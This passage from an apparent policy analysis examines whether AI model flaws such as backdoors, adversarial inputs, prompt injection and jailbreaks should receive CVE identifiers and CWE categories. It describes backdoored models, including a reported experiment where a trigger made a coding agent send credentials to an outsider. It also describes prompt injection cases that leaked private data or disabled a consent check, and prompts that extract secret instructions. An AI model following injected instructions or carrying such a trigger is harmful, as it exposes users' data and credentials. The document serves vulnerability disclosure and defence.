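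Lai and Spring agree with NVIDIA on several points. They think software that opens model files should guard against untrusted code. They also think AI-specific problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break into the server can change the model's outputs directly. For attacks that recover training data, they suggest restricting access to the model as tightly as access to the data. NVIDIA favours this kind of application-level control, but it is no use once the weights are public.

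Lai and Spring call adversarial inputs "practically different" from both ordinary input validation and the evasion of security tools, even if the concepts are similar. If they are right, NVIDIA can't treat these inputs as just another case of unchecked input that the application is responsible for. A numbering authority would also have some reason to doubt that the rule on imperfect detection (4.1.6) covers them. Lai and Spring don't draw either conclusion, and they wrote before that rule took its present form.

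Spring returned to the subject in April 2026 in a talk called "AI Systems Are Software Systems" at VulnCon, a conference that FIRST and the CVE Program organise. Uribe (2026) reports in *Best of VulnCon 2026* that Spring said the CVE rules should apply to AI systems too. Many of the existing rules for numbering authorities would carry over, some would need changes, and the program would have to write some new ones. This goes further than the 2023 article, which didn't discuss the assignment rules.

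Spring also compared models and datasets to libraries and configuration files. If a model is like a library, a flaw in it gets its own ID, which products that include the model share. CVE treats configuration files in two ways. An administrator's bad setting on one server gets no ID, but an insecure default that the supplier ships can get one. By analogy, a bank that trains the cheque reader further on its own badly labelled cheques has only a local problem, while a supplier that publishes a poisoned dataset for others to train on has shipped something like an insecure default.

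MITRE cites both the article and the talk in its notes on CWE's AI entries, and it questions a premise of NVIDIA's argument. CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from the design, the code, the configuration or, as in machine learning, the data. MITRE therefore considers the distinction between control and data less fundamental than AI developers tend to think. On this view, the fact that weights are data and not code isn't enough to support NVIDIA's argument. However, MITRE is writing about weakness categories, and an authority could accept all of this and still name the application as the affected product.

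In January 2025 the CVE Program's AI working group reported on a survey that asked members whether they would assign IDs in specific cases. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the minutes of the CVE Board. The group was also still trying to clarify basic terms, including the difference between a model, a system, an architecture and a parameter. Without agreement on those terms, two authorities could both say that "the model" is vulnerable and mean different products.

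### A backdoored release of the cheque reader

Suppose the cheque reader's supplier publishes version 2.1, and thousands of banks download it. Someone had slipped cheques with a small star in the corner into the training data, all labelled 9,000. A researcher notices that version 2.1 reads any starred cheque as 9,000 and tells the supplier, which traces the error to one batch of data and releases version 2.2, retrained without that batch. Version 2.0 predates the batch, so only version 2.1 has the backdoor.

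Most of the difficulties with earlier cases disappear here. The affected version is a particular file, identifiable by its hash. The cause is a batch of data that the supplier can identify and remove. The remedy is to install version 2.2 or go back to 2.0. "Fixed" also means more than it does for evasion, because the supplier has removed the cause and can check that stars no longer have an effect.

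The answer to both of NVIDIA's questions is yes, because the misreading breaches the bank's policy of paying the amount on the cheque and no other supplier's model has the same trigger. NVIDIA accepts that poisoned weights can be "a discrete, trackable artifact", but gives no example of an authority assigning an ID to such a file.

NVIDIA limits its exception to deliberate poisoning of the training data and lists tampered weights among the supply chain problems that don't belong in CVE. This distinction is hard to justify. An attacker who edits the finished file so that the model reads starred cheques as 9,000 produces the same behaviour as one who poisons the training data. The banks have to take the same action in both cases, and they may never learn which method the attacker used.

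Under the CVE Program's rules, an authority can assign an ID in two ways. Rule 4.1.8 covers products modified to be malicious, so it fits an edited file better than version 2.1, which was flawed from the start and which nobody modified after training. But the authority doesn't need 4.1.8 for version 2.1. The supplier has found an exploitable flaw in its own product, other authorities should accept the supplier's judgement, and the banks all have to act. In that case, the ordinary rules recommend assigning an ID, while 4.1.8 only allows it.

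CVE-2024-3094 is a precedent from ordinary software. It covers a backdoor that someone planted in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Users needed to know whether they had either version and, if so, that they should go back to an earlier one, and the banks need the same information.

The backdoor also makes it easier to decide whether a copy has the same flaw. If a bank has trained version 2.1 further on its own cheques, it can test the copy on starred cheques. The result may be ambiguous, since a copy might respond to the star only half the time, but this test is much more direct than comparing weights. A company that sells a cheque scanner containing version 2.1 can also refer to the existing ID when it replaces the model, because the rules forbid treating the replacement of a vulnerable component as a new vulnerability.

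The case is harder if the attacker downloads version 2.0, plants the backdoor and publishes the result under a similar name. A numbering authority that isn't the supplier should normally make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier, but here the supplier is the attacker. The CVE Program lets an authority of last resort skip this step if the supplier is not itself a numbering authority. The record should name the attacker's file as the affected product and could list the original as unaffected, so that the original supplier wouldn't have to explain that its own file is safe.

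### How cheap and how well hidden a backdoor can be

A recent experiment suggests that such files are easy to make. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "AI"* quotes an account, posted on 16 October 2026, by a team that planted a backdoor in a small open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download. The team needed only an open base model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, and put the cost at almost nothing.

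The team tried the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then on one with 7 billion. They connected the larger model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. The model answered every ordinary request normally, but when the trigger appeared, it sent the project's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to an outsider. The weights contained only the web address of the harmful instructions, so whoever controlled the address could change what the backdoor did months later without retraining the model.

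That last detail makes the backdoor hard to score in a CVE Record. An analyst could score it as a minor nuisance on the day of publication, and the attacker could repurpose it to steal credentials the next week. The analyst would do better to score what the attacker could make the model do than what the model did in the test.

The experiment also gives NVIDIA a partial reply. A coding tool that asked the user before each outgoing connection, or that kept credentials away from the model, could have prevented the theft even with the backdoored weights. Such controls are worth having for agents that act on a computer, whether or not anyone suspects the model. They help the bank much less, because the cheque reader's only harmful act is to return a wrong number, and the application can't detect that 9,000 is wrong unless a person or a second model also reads the cheque. If the bank had a second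 model that it trusted more, it could use that one instead.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor. If one genuine cheque in a million has a star in the right corner, a test on 10,000 cheques has about a 1% chance of including one. A bank could therefore check version 2.1 carefully, find that it is as accurate as 2.0, and install it.

Further training is also an uncertain remedy, and a clean copy of the model is safer if one is available. Training corrects errors that appear in its examples, so if none of a bank's own cheques has a star, training on them doesn't directly teach the model to stop reading stars as 9,000. The backdoor may still fade as the weights change, but a bank that doesn't know the trigger can't check. In a second study that the blog quotes, fine-tuning and several other methods failed to reveal functions that researchers had hidden in a model's weights.

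As deliberate research demonstrations, neither of these experimental models could get a CVE ID.

### Whether provenance checks would serve better

NVIDIA thinks supply chain measures often handle backdoored weights better than CVE does. Its examples include authenticity checks, which establish that a file comes from its stated supplier, and data provenance, a record of where training data came from.

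A digital signature is a common authenticity check. The supplier signs the file's hash with a secret key, and the bank's software verifies the signature before loading the model. This would stop an attacker who swaps the cheque reader's weights for an edited copy, because the edited copy would have a different hash. The check works before anyone knows that the copy has a backdoor, whereas an authority needs evidence of a vulnerability before it can assign a CVE ID.

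But the signature would not have protected the banks from version 2.1, because the supplier didn't know the training data was poisoned and would have signed the file. Tracking the data's provenance might have kept the starred cheques out, but banks that have already installed 2.1 need a warning that it is unsafe.

Signatures are also of limited use for the many altered models that circulate online. The team behind the backdoor experiment warns in particular about "abliterated" models, which someone has edited to stop them refusing requests. People download these models because they differ from the original, so checking that the file matches the original doesn't help. A signature from the person who made the changes would identify them, which isn't very informative if they are a stranger.

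Component lists are a more promising measure, and they complement CVE IDs. In May 2026, CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) reported that CISA and its G7 partners had published minimum elements for AI bills of materials, which cover models, datasets, providers and other dependencies. The elements are neither exhaustive nor mandatory. A bank with such a list could find within minutes that its cheque scanner contains version 2.1, but it would have no reason to look unless it learned that 2.1 has a backdoor. A CVE Record is the usual way to publish that information.

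*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts CVE Records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories, one of which is "AI Supply Chain". This treats supply chain problems as possible subjects of CVE Records, so NVIDIA's choice between supply chain measures and CVE is partly a false one.

A stronger version of NVIDIA's point concerns volume. If backdoored models cost almost nothing to make, attackers could upload hundreds under invented names, and assigning each one a CVE ID would be much like numbering every malware sample. The repository can delete these files faster than an authority can write records for them. IDs seem worth the effort mainly when a model has a genuine supplier or many users, because deleting the download doesn't remove the copies people already have.

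### Flaws common to all models and flaws peculiar to one

NVIDIA's argument is strongest when a proposed CVE ID would record only that a model is susceptible to evasion, or that someone with enough queries could copy it, because the model's owner could have assumed this already. The CVE Program's AI working group likewise attributes most problems to applications.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and backdoors aren't the only ones. A hospital might publish a model that completes one patient's record word for word when someone types the first line. If other hospitals' models don't do this, and retraining without the record would remove the fault, then the flaw is as specific to that model as a backdoor would be. An application could block that particular output, but anyone who downloaded the weights could run them without the application. NVIDIA's general position on data leakage would still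 rule out a CVE ID.

A CVE ID would be less useful here than for a backdoor. The patient is at risk, but the model's users would have to act on the ID, and since they aren't in danger themselves, they may not bother to replace their copies. The ID would mostly help companies that redistribute the model and want to stop leaking the record.

NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome that it doesn't mention in its post. It publishes models, including the Nemotron family of language models, and under its proposal it would rarely have to publish CVE Records for them. This doesn't make its argument wrong, and NVIDIA's interests don't all favor the proposal, which would direct the IDs to AI frameworks, because NVIDIA supplies those too.

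NVIDIA's interest matters more because of the assignment rules. NVIDIA is a numbering authority, so it normally gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw in its own products receives a CVE ID. A researcher who finds a peculiar flaw in one of its models would probably have to answer the post's arguments before getting an ID. NVIDIA couldn't refuse merely because the product is an AI model, but it could reply that the model is performing inference as designed, and the researcher would then have to open a dispute.

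## Prompt injection and jailbreaks: which receive identifiers

Suppliers already assign CVE IDs to prompt injection flaws in applications built around language models, and NVIDIA thinks IDs belong with those applications. Jailbreaks rarely qualify, because a user who gets past a model's refusals usually gains unwanted text but no access to anyone else's data or systems.

### GitLab and Microsoft 365 Copilot

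Attackers could extract private data through a flaw in GitLab, a platform where software teams store code and track their work, and through another in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Microsoft's office software. CIRCL's *CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the record of the GitLab flaw, and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has the record of the Copilot flaw.

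| | GitLab Enterprise Edition | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-2024-3303 | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Affected versions | From 16.0 until the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 | None listed (hosted service) |
| Impact | An attacker can extract the contents of a private issue | An unauthorised attacker can obtain information over a network |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 6.4 | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD |
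| CWE category | CWE-1427, on outside input in prompts | CWE-74, on injection in general |
| Remedy | Upgrade to a fixed version | Official fix by Microsoft |

GitLab described the flaw in one sentence, but its scoring choices add some detail. The attack was difficult, and it required an account with few privileges and some action by another user. Perhaps the attacker left an instruction in text on GitLab, and a colleague with access to the private issue then used an AI feature that read both. GitLab also assumed serious harm to integrity, which its description doesn't mention. Without that assumption, the score would be 4.8.

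The details of GitLab's fix aren't public. The record links to an issue and a bug bounty report, but both require permission to read. GitLab may have limited what the AI feature could read, changed how it assembled prompts, or closed the route by which the text got out. Customers can still use the record like any other, by comparing their version number with the fixed ones, either themselves or with a scanner.

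The Copilot record is less useful in that respect. Microsoft tagged the product as an exclusively hosted service and put a dash where the version would go. It marked the flaw as having an official fix but didn't describe the fix. Microsoft describes the flaw as "Ai command injection", not prompt injection, though the record links to an outside research team's report on the EchoLeak attack.

Microsoft and NVD agree that an attacker needed no login and no action from the victim. But Microsoft assumed a slight loss of integrity and an effect beyond the vulnerable component, while NVD assumed neither. An effect "beyond the component" is hard to define for an AI assistant, because its purpose is to read emails and documents that other services store. If Copilot is the component and the mailbox is separate, Microsoft's higher score is better.

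*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the Copilot flaw's record with its change history, shows that the flaw's category changed from CWE-77, "command injection", to CWE-74 on 20 February 2026. A search for CWE-1427 will find the GitLab flaw but not the Copilot one, although in both an attacker got a language model to follow injected instructions.

### What a new version leaves in place

Neither record mentions retraining a model or names the model that followed the injected text. This makes sense if the vulnerability is the leak. Suppose an email tells an assistant to put the user's password in a web address and load it. The supplier can stop the assistant from loading addresses that the model has written. The model would still follow the email's instructions, but the password would not leak. This fixes the leak but only mitigates the model's tendency to follow injected text, so the supplier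 can truthfully mark the CVE ID as fixed while the tendency remains.

Two flaws in MuleSoft Anypoint Code Builder, a Salesforce programming tool, have the category CWE-1427. Salesforce published both records on 4 November 2025.

- CVE-2025-10875 allows code injection and affects versions before 1.11.6.
- CVE-2025-64318 allows an attacker to manipulate configuration files and affects versions before 1.12.1.

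Version 1.11.6 therefore fixed the first flaw but still had the second. The flaws were two things that the application allowed the model to do, and Salesforce could fix them separately, so they received separate IDs. If the flaw were the model's openness to injected text, the same version couldn't have both fixed it and still had it.

(The machine-readable product field for the second flaw has the wrong limit, 1.11.6. A scanner that relies on it would miss the versions from 1.11.6 until the fix.)

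The application's role is even clearer in CVE-2026-78379, which GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists under the same category. It affects Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of tools for AI agents. One of these tools runs Python code, but only after a person consents. A crafted prompt could get the model to call it through another tool, with a setting that turned off the consent request. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. Requiring consent is one of the better protections against prompt injection because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but here it failed because of how one tool passed settings to another.

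Tenable, a security company and numbering authority, came closest to naming a model as the affected product. Its record CVE-2025-36730 lists the AI code editor Windsurf as the product, but specifies version 1.10.7 "in Write mode using SWE-1 model". An attacker could put instructions in a filename, and Windsurf would add the filename to the user's prompt and follow the instructions. It isn't clear from the record whether SWE-1 is part of the flaw or only the model Tenable tested, which matters to a user who could switch to another model. Tenable listed no fixed version.

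Microsoft's CVE-2025-59252 (GCVE, 2025), published four months after the earlier Copilot record, has the same title but covers Copilot in Word. It is also a command injection that discloses information. The description is too brief to show whether the two attacks were similar, but Microsoft evidently regarded them as separate flaws, as one would expect when each fix closes one route for data to leave an application.

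All these authorities have given each application its own ID. Under rule 4.2.14, this in effect treats language models as something a developer can use securely, or at least doesn't rule that out. A single ID for the technique would require proof that no application can safely give a language model both private data and untrusted text.

### Refused text and lost data

Suppose a supplier sells banks a chat assistant for their customers. One customer tricks it into writing an obscene poem, though its developer trained it to refuse such requests. Another uses the same trick to get a stranger's account balance. Both customers have jailbroken the assistant, but only the second has breached confidentiality.

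The second flaw can get an ID, and the affected product would be the assistant. The assistant should never have been able to look up another customer's account, whatever the model output. The supplier can fix this by making every lookup use the access rights of the logged-in customer. The customer could still jailbreak the model, but would only learn their own balance.

The poem may embarrass the bank, but the bank has lost no data and its systems still run correctly, so the poem lacks the security impact that rule 4.1.2 requires.

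Supporters of CVE IDs for jailbreaks could answer that some text that models are meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon, is far more dangerous than a leaked account balance, and that a developer's refusal rules are a kind of security policy. This is a serious argument about which flaws deserve attention, but a weak one for assigning CVE IDs, because the harm comes from what someone later does with the text, not from a loss of control over the product or its data.

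The argument that a jailbreak harms integrity because the developer didn't intend the output is too broad, since it would also cover hallucinations, which are confident false statements by a model. By that standard, every language model would have countless vulnerabilities.

The rule on imperfect detection (4.1.6) can be another obstacle to assigning an identifier. If an authority regards trained refusals as a detection or mitigation technique, one more prompt that gets past them would not count as a vulnerability.

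Prompt injection usually involves several of these failures at once. The injected text gets past a filter, the model follows it, and the application then does something the user didn't want. Rule 4.1.6 applies to the first step but not the third. Similarly, a browser flaw is still a vulnerability even if the virus that exploits it first got past a scanner.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, call this view outcome-oriented. It holds that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. The alternative view is that AI flaws are special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data. Piao and colleagues studied the vulnerability disclosure and bug bounty policies of 264 AI suppliers to find out which flaws the suppliers accept reports about. Two researchers independently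 coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816), and one of them then coded the rest.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that put it in scope |
|---|---|
| Flaws defined by a security goal, such as unauthorised data access | 91% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

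Some suppliers therefore treat prompt injection and jailbreaks differently. The percentages come from a small group, since only 48 of the 264 suppliers mention AI flaws. Even if all 48 took a position on jailbreaks, 27% would be only 13 suppliers. Accepting a report is also a much smaller commitment than publishing a CVE Record. A supplier may pay for a new jailbreak and use it to retrain its model without ever considering a CVE ID.

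The figure for adversarial examples is surprisingly high given how poorly they fit the CVE rules. Suppliers apparently want to hear about many flaws that a numbering authority would have good reason not to assign CVE identifiers to.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents. Most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, while the suppliers mainly addressed technical vulnerabilities. So the problems most often reported publicly are among those least likely to get a CVE ID, which is a reason to track them another way.

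### The CVE Program's guidance

The CVE Program made AI flaws eligible for identifiers before it had decided which ones should receive them. According to notes by the CVE Program (2024), a presentation on the new rules at an October 2024 workshop for numbering authorities described technology-neutral assignment as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" That December, a CVE Board member said it was urgent to define guardrails for AI because outside organisations might otherwise shape what CVE covers.

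In January 2025, an AI working group that had been meeting since August 2024 reported mixed results from its survey on which cases members would give CVE IDs. It was also planning guardrails for assigning IDs and a series of blog posts on terminology, case studies and how to interpret the rules for AI (CVE Board, 2025). The Board wanted the posts partly to explain the reasoning early, so that formal guidance would not surprise anyone (CVE Board minutes, 8 January).

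The group's post went live on 18 February 2025. The next day, the CVE Board heard that a separate working group on AI in CWE had commented on the post, and that the two groups were cooperating on cases that might need a new or revised CWE category, either instead of a CVE ID or in addition to one.

Yonatan Keller, of the security company Zafran, has summarised the working group's early conclusions. As Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, reports them, the group separates two kinds of prompt injection:

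- cases that are essentially a bypass of detection, which generally should not get an ID
- cases that produce a classic security weakness, such as hidden functionality or the exposure of personal data, which can get one

GitLab's private issue and Copilot's disclosure of information clearly belong to the second kind, while the obscene poem is closer to the first. "Hidden functionality" is harder to apply. It would presumably cover a prompt that switches on an administrator's command that the supplier meant to keep from ordinary users, but someone could stretch it to include any ability the developer trained the model not to use.

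GitLab, Salesforce and Amazon have all patched prompt injection flaws, and their records list the fixed versions. Keller also writes that prompt injection typically gets no ID, since it concerns a system's behaviour and not a discrete defect that someone can patch. These patches show that the claim is too sweeping.

By 1 October 2025 the working group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products. The CVE Board asked for precise guidance that would distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Members broadly supported a related proposal to put case studies on the CVE website, with numbering authorities contributing examples.

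Case studies would probably help authorities more than another definition. The existing definition already requires a vulnerability to have a security impact, but authorities have not agreed on whether a case meets that requirement when, for example, an assistant reveals its developer's hidden instructions but no customer data.

The CVE Program doesn't appear to have published the playbook in the 14 months since. In July 2026 it held a public forum on AI, for which more than 700 people registered, but it was about using AI to find vulnerabilities in all kinds of software. The forum notes (CVE Program, 2026) list duplicates, false positives and overworked maintainers among the main concerns. This topic understandably took priority over flaws in models, given how fast the number of records has grown. For now, each supplier has to interpret the general rules for itself.

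### OpenAI's policy as a numbering authority

OpenAI published its interpretation on 20 November 2025. Its policy covers security vulnerabilities that outsiders report and that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI encourages people to report through separate channels.

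Prompt injection isn't among the examples. An injection that leaks a user's data compromises confidentiality, so it seems to fall within the policy. But OpenAI also requires a flaw to be exploitable and important before it will assign an ID, and it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". It generally assigns IDs for flaws in software it distributes, including those that users have to act on.

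Whether a prompt injection flaw gets a CVE ID can depend more on where the software runs than on what the attacker achieved. If a hidden instruction in a project's files makes Codex CLI, which OpenAI distributes, send the user's passwords to a stranger, the flaw could get an ID because users have to install a new version. If the same instruction makes the hosted version of ChatGPT send the same passwords, the flaw generally would not get one.

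A practical reason for this is that customers can't patch OpenAI's servers, so a security team would have nothing to install in response to an ID for a flaw there.

Microsoft made the opposite choice for Copilot. In June 2024 it began to publish CVE Records for cloud vulnerabilities that need no action from customers, and Google followed with a similar initiative, which the CVE Board discussed that December. Customers may need to know about a flaw even when they have nothing to install. A hospital whose staff used Copilot, for example, may need to find out whether patients' data leaked before the flaw was fixed, and it can't ask about a flaw it has never heard of. Microsoft's approach is better for flaws that expose private data. Few people would need an ID for a server-side flaw that the supplier fixed before anyone could have used it.

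OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks is easier to defend, since it matches the requirement for a security impact. But an attack on an agent may begin with a jailbreak and end with stolen files. If the person sorting reports labels it a jailbreak because of the first step, the report will go to the safety channel and never be considered for a CVE ID. Sorting reports by the consequences of the attack would avoid this.

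### When a supplier declines to number its own hosted model

Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including new kinds of prompt injection, a way to bypass safety mechanisms and a way to extract users' private information. Keller cites these as examples of flaws that typically get no ID.

If Tenable requested a CVE ID for one of the leaks, OpenAI would have the right of first refusal because it is the supplier and a numbering authority. It could plausibly reply in three ways.

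OpenAI might agree that the leak is a vulnerability and fix it, but decline to assign an ID because the flaw is server-side. If the flaw isn't yet public, Tenable could then go to an authority of last resort without starting a dispute, or assign the ID itself if its own scope allows.

OpenAI might instead answer that the leak is model behaviour and not a vulnerability. Tenable would then have to open a dispute or, if the flaw were already public, get a Root to decide. Tenable should win for a leak of private data but would probably lose for the bypass of safety mechanisms, unless the bypass led to some further harm.

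The third possibility is that OpenAI claims no authority because its policy excludes model safety. This reply would be risky for a supplier that wants to keep control. If such flaws are outside its scope as a numbering authority, it has no right of first refusal. If they are inside its scope but it has announced that it won't number them, it loses that right for any flaw that is already public. The rule on server-side issues is less clear because it includes the word "generally", so OpenAI could say that it decides each case separately.

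So a supplier can't veto an ID for its hosted model, but it can make one hard to get because outsiders know so little about the model. Although an authority of last resort can download a vulnerable program and test it, it can't download ChatGPT, and the supplier may have changed the model or the application by the time the authority looks. The authority would have to rely on the researcher's screenshots and whatever the supplier chooses to confirm.

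These authorities are also busy, and their rules allow them to limit their effort when resources are short, for instance by not publishing their own advisory (CVE Program). At the July 2026 forum, Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues and said that authorities of last resort had to make decisions with incomplete technical information and depended on suppliers for knowledge of the product. They seem unlikely to prioritize a flaw that nobody can patch in a model that outsiders cannot inspect.

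Other AI companies can't easily number these flaws either. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers leading AI companies a role in numbering vulnerabilities they discover in other organisations' products. The pilot will run for six months before a review. A company with this role must not assign an ID if the product's supplier is a numbering authority, so it couldn't number a flaw in ChatGPT that OpenAI had declined to number.

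The pilot allows participants to assign CVE IDs to flaws in products whose supplier is not a numbering authority. They have to contact the supplier, offer it the choice of another authority, and wait 72 hours. A flaw in a small company's chatbot could therefore get an ID more easily than the same flaw in ChatGPT. Participants also have to provide reproducible evidence and have a human validate each finding. If a model gives different answers to the same prompt, reproducing an injection may take many attempts, so a success rate would be better evidence than a single transcript.

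The CVE Program designed the pilot for flaws that AI finds, most of which will be ordinary bugs in code. Its restrictions suit that purpose because they prevent two authorities from numbering the same bug. They also incidentally protect the suppliers most likely to have an unusual policy on model flaws.

### How few records concern attacks on models

The 2025 study by Maugeri gives some idea of how often such flaws get a CVE ID. It used a system of several AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE Records from 2021 to 2025. In this "actor-critic" design, one agent proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system then matched the attacks on AI to categories in a NIST taxonomy.

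| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as a bug in a machine learning library | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI, meaning attacks directed at AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-relevant records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two thirds of the AI-relevant records therefore concern ordinary bugs. Even the adversarial third is mostly unusable as a count of model flaws. The GitLab flaw, for example, presumably belongs in that third because the attacker used prompt injection, but GitLab fixed it with a new version of its application. The number of records for flaws that only retraining could remove must be below 670, perhaps far below.

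These figures are also sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. More than 127,000 of the records are not about attacks on AI. If the classifier wrongly put 0.5% of those in the adversarial category, it would add about 640 records, nearly the whole total. It probably also missed some adversarial records, since many CVE descriptions are a single sentence. Microsoft's description of the Copilot flaw at least contains the word "Ai". If a supplier wrote only "information disclosure", the classifier would have no sign that the flaw involved AI. Maugeri recommends including full advisories and CWE entries in future work, which would help with this.

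In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 2,130 AI-related CVE IDs in 2025, up 34.6% from the year before. That is about 4.4% of all the IDs published that year, and more than Maugeri's total for the whole period. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because the higher one includes software such as the servers that connect AI agents to other tools, and "AI-related" is broad enough for either figure to be reasonable. A reported surge in AI vulnerabilities is therefore poor evidence that flaws in models are getting CVE IDs.

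Adversarial records became more common from 2024, but several categories in NIST's taxonomy still had few or none. These low counts do not show that the attacks are rare. Jailbreaks are extremely common but hardly appear in CVE, because the authorities that assign IDs have reason to leave them out. Whether a flaw in a hosted model receives an ID depends on the supplier's policy. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI suppliers had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, so a researcher who finds a flaw in one of their models may not know where to report it or request an ID.

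## The AI entries in the CWE catalogue

A flaw that doesn't qualify for a CVE ID may still result from a kind of mistake that CWE describes. Version 4.20 of the catalogue, released in April 2026, contains 944 weaknesses, and MITRE lists four of them as specific to AI.

| Entry | The mistake | Who can correct it | Level | Is retraining a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Failing to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system | The developer of the model or of the application | Class | Yes |
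| CWE-1426 | Using a generative model's output without checking it properly | Mainly the application's developer | Base | Yes, alongside checks in the application |
| CWE-1427 | Building prompts in a way that mixes outside text with the developer's instructions | Mainly the application's developer | Base | Yes, alongside changes to the application |
| CWE-1434 | Running a generative model with settings that cause too many errors | Whoever chooses the settings | Base | Not for settings that apply only when the model runs |

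All four definitions begin with "the product", meaning something that contains or uses a model. This is close to NVIDIA's view that the fault lies in the application. But the remedies for three of the entries include training the model differently, so MITRE treats the weights as correctable too.

### Adversarial inputs

MITRE's CWE-1039 dates from March 2018, two years before CERT/CC's note on gradient descent. It covers products that use machine learning to recognise complex inputs, such as images or speech, but don't properly detect or handle inputs crafted to be misidentified.

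When a forger alters a cheque, the altered image is the attack, and the weakness is that the bank's system misreads the image and nothing catches the error. The weakness exists before any forgery, so a developer can look for it beforehand. Two banks can use the same model and only one have the weakness, because the other sends every large cheque to a clerk.

CWE-1039 still describes the mistake vaguely. Programmers can follow the entry for buffer overflows by checking the length of the input, but "inadequate" handling of adversarial inputs means little more than that the defences weren't good enough. MITRE suggests some underlying causes, such as too little training data or testing. It also notes that this part of the catalogue lacks more specific entries, perhaps because of a lack of research. Authorities may assign CWE-1039 only after searching carefully for the original mistake and finding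 no entry that fits better.

The suggested remedies include adversarial training and pruning, which removes the weights that matter least to the task. Both require changing the model. A bank that bought the model and can't change it could instead compare its answers with another model's, filter its inputs, or refer uncertain cases to a person.

MITRE also includes chatbots in CWE-1039, where it says jailbreaks are "better known as prompt injection attacks". This blurs the distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection, which numbering authorities need to maintain, and it overlaps with CWE-1427.

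Few CVE records have the CWE-1039 label. cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039* lists three, including one for Aidex, where a logged-in user could list other people's credentials. That description doesn't make clear what the product failed to recognise. The label fits better in OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644*, which concerns a way to spoof Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login. The Face ID records describe a very similar flaw but have general authentication labels or none, so a search for CWE-1039 would miss them.

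### Prompts and unchecked output

MITRE's CWE-1427 covers products that put outside text into a prompt so that the model can't distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. It is a more specific form of command injection (CWE-77), and MITRE allows its use as a label for vulnerabilities.

One of MITRE's examples is a small program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The program pastes whatever the user types into the prompt, so a user can add an instruction to write a pirate poem. The developer can fix this without changing the model by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits.

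This fix works because valid input has a rigid format. But an email assistant has to accept ordinary sentences, and no simple pattern separates an innocent request from a malicious one. MITRE rates cleaning the input as highly effective, but also says that the model often has no way to recognise malicious instructions. That rating seems right for the small program but too generous for the email assistant.

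Another example is a joke-telling assistant with a secret token in its instructions. A user can get the token by asking the assistant to repeat it. MITRE suggests telling the model to refuse, but adds that a developer could keep the secret out of the instructions. Removing the secret is much better, because a model can't reveal something it was never given.

MITRE also recommends training the model to ignore malicious inputs. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, developers should run each test several times, and test again whenever the weights change, such as after retraining.

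CWE-1427 is meant for mistakes in how a product builds prompts, so it doesn't suit every case of prompt injection, even though MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternative term for it. MITRE warns that the root cause may be different for jailbreaks and for prompts built from third-party sources that the product shouldn't have trusted. An instruction hidden in an incoming email is a standard example of prompt injection, but it could fall under the second exception.

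MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that use a model's output without properly checking it against the intended security, content or privacy policy. In MITRE's example, a graphical interface for ChatGPT checked what users typed but not what the model returned, so the output could contain a script that ran in someone's browser. The main remedy is to treat the output as untrusted and give the model few privileges. MITRE also suggests using good and bad examples in training, which might make harmful output less common, but the output would still need checking.

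MITRE discourages labelling flaws as CWE-1426 because analysts often misinterpret it and the entry may change. It recommended CWE-77 instead for most prompt injection. The CWE-1426 entry still gave that advice in version 4.17, although MITRE had added the more specific CWE-1427 the previous November, so two analysts could each follow MITRE's guidance and label the same flaw differently. GCVE's *CWE-1426* lists three CVE IDs with the discouraged label, including one for GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

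### Model settings

MITRE's CWE-1434 covers settings that make a generative model produce too many erroneous or unexpected outputs. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks the next word. The model gives each candidate word a score z and picks it with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature.

In MITRE's example, someone sets a coding assistant's temperature to 1.5 instead of the default of 1, which makes the assistant more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can predict some of the invented names, publish malicious packages under them and wait for users to install one. MITRE suggests lowering the temperature to 0.2.

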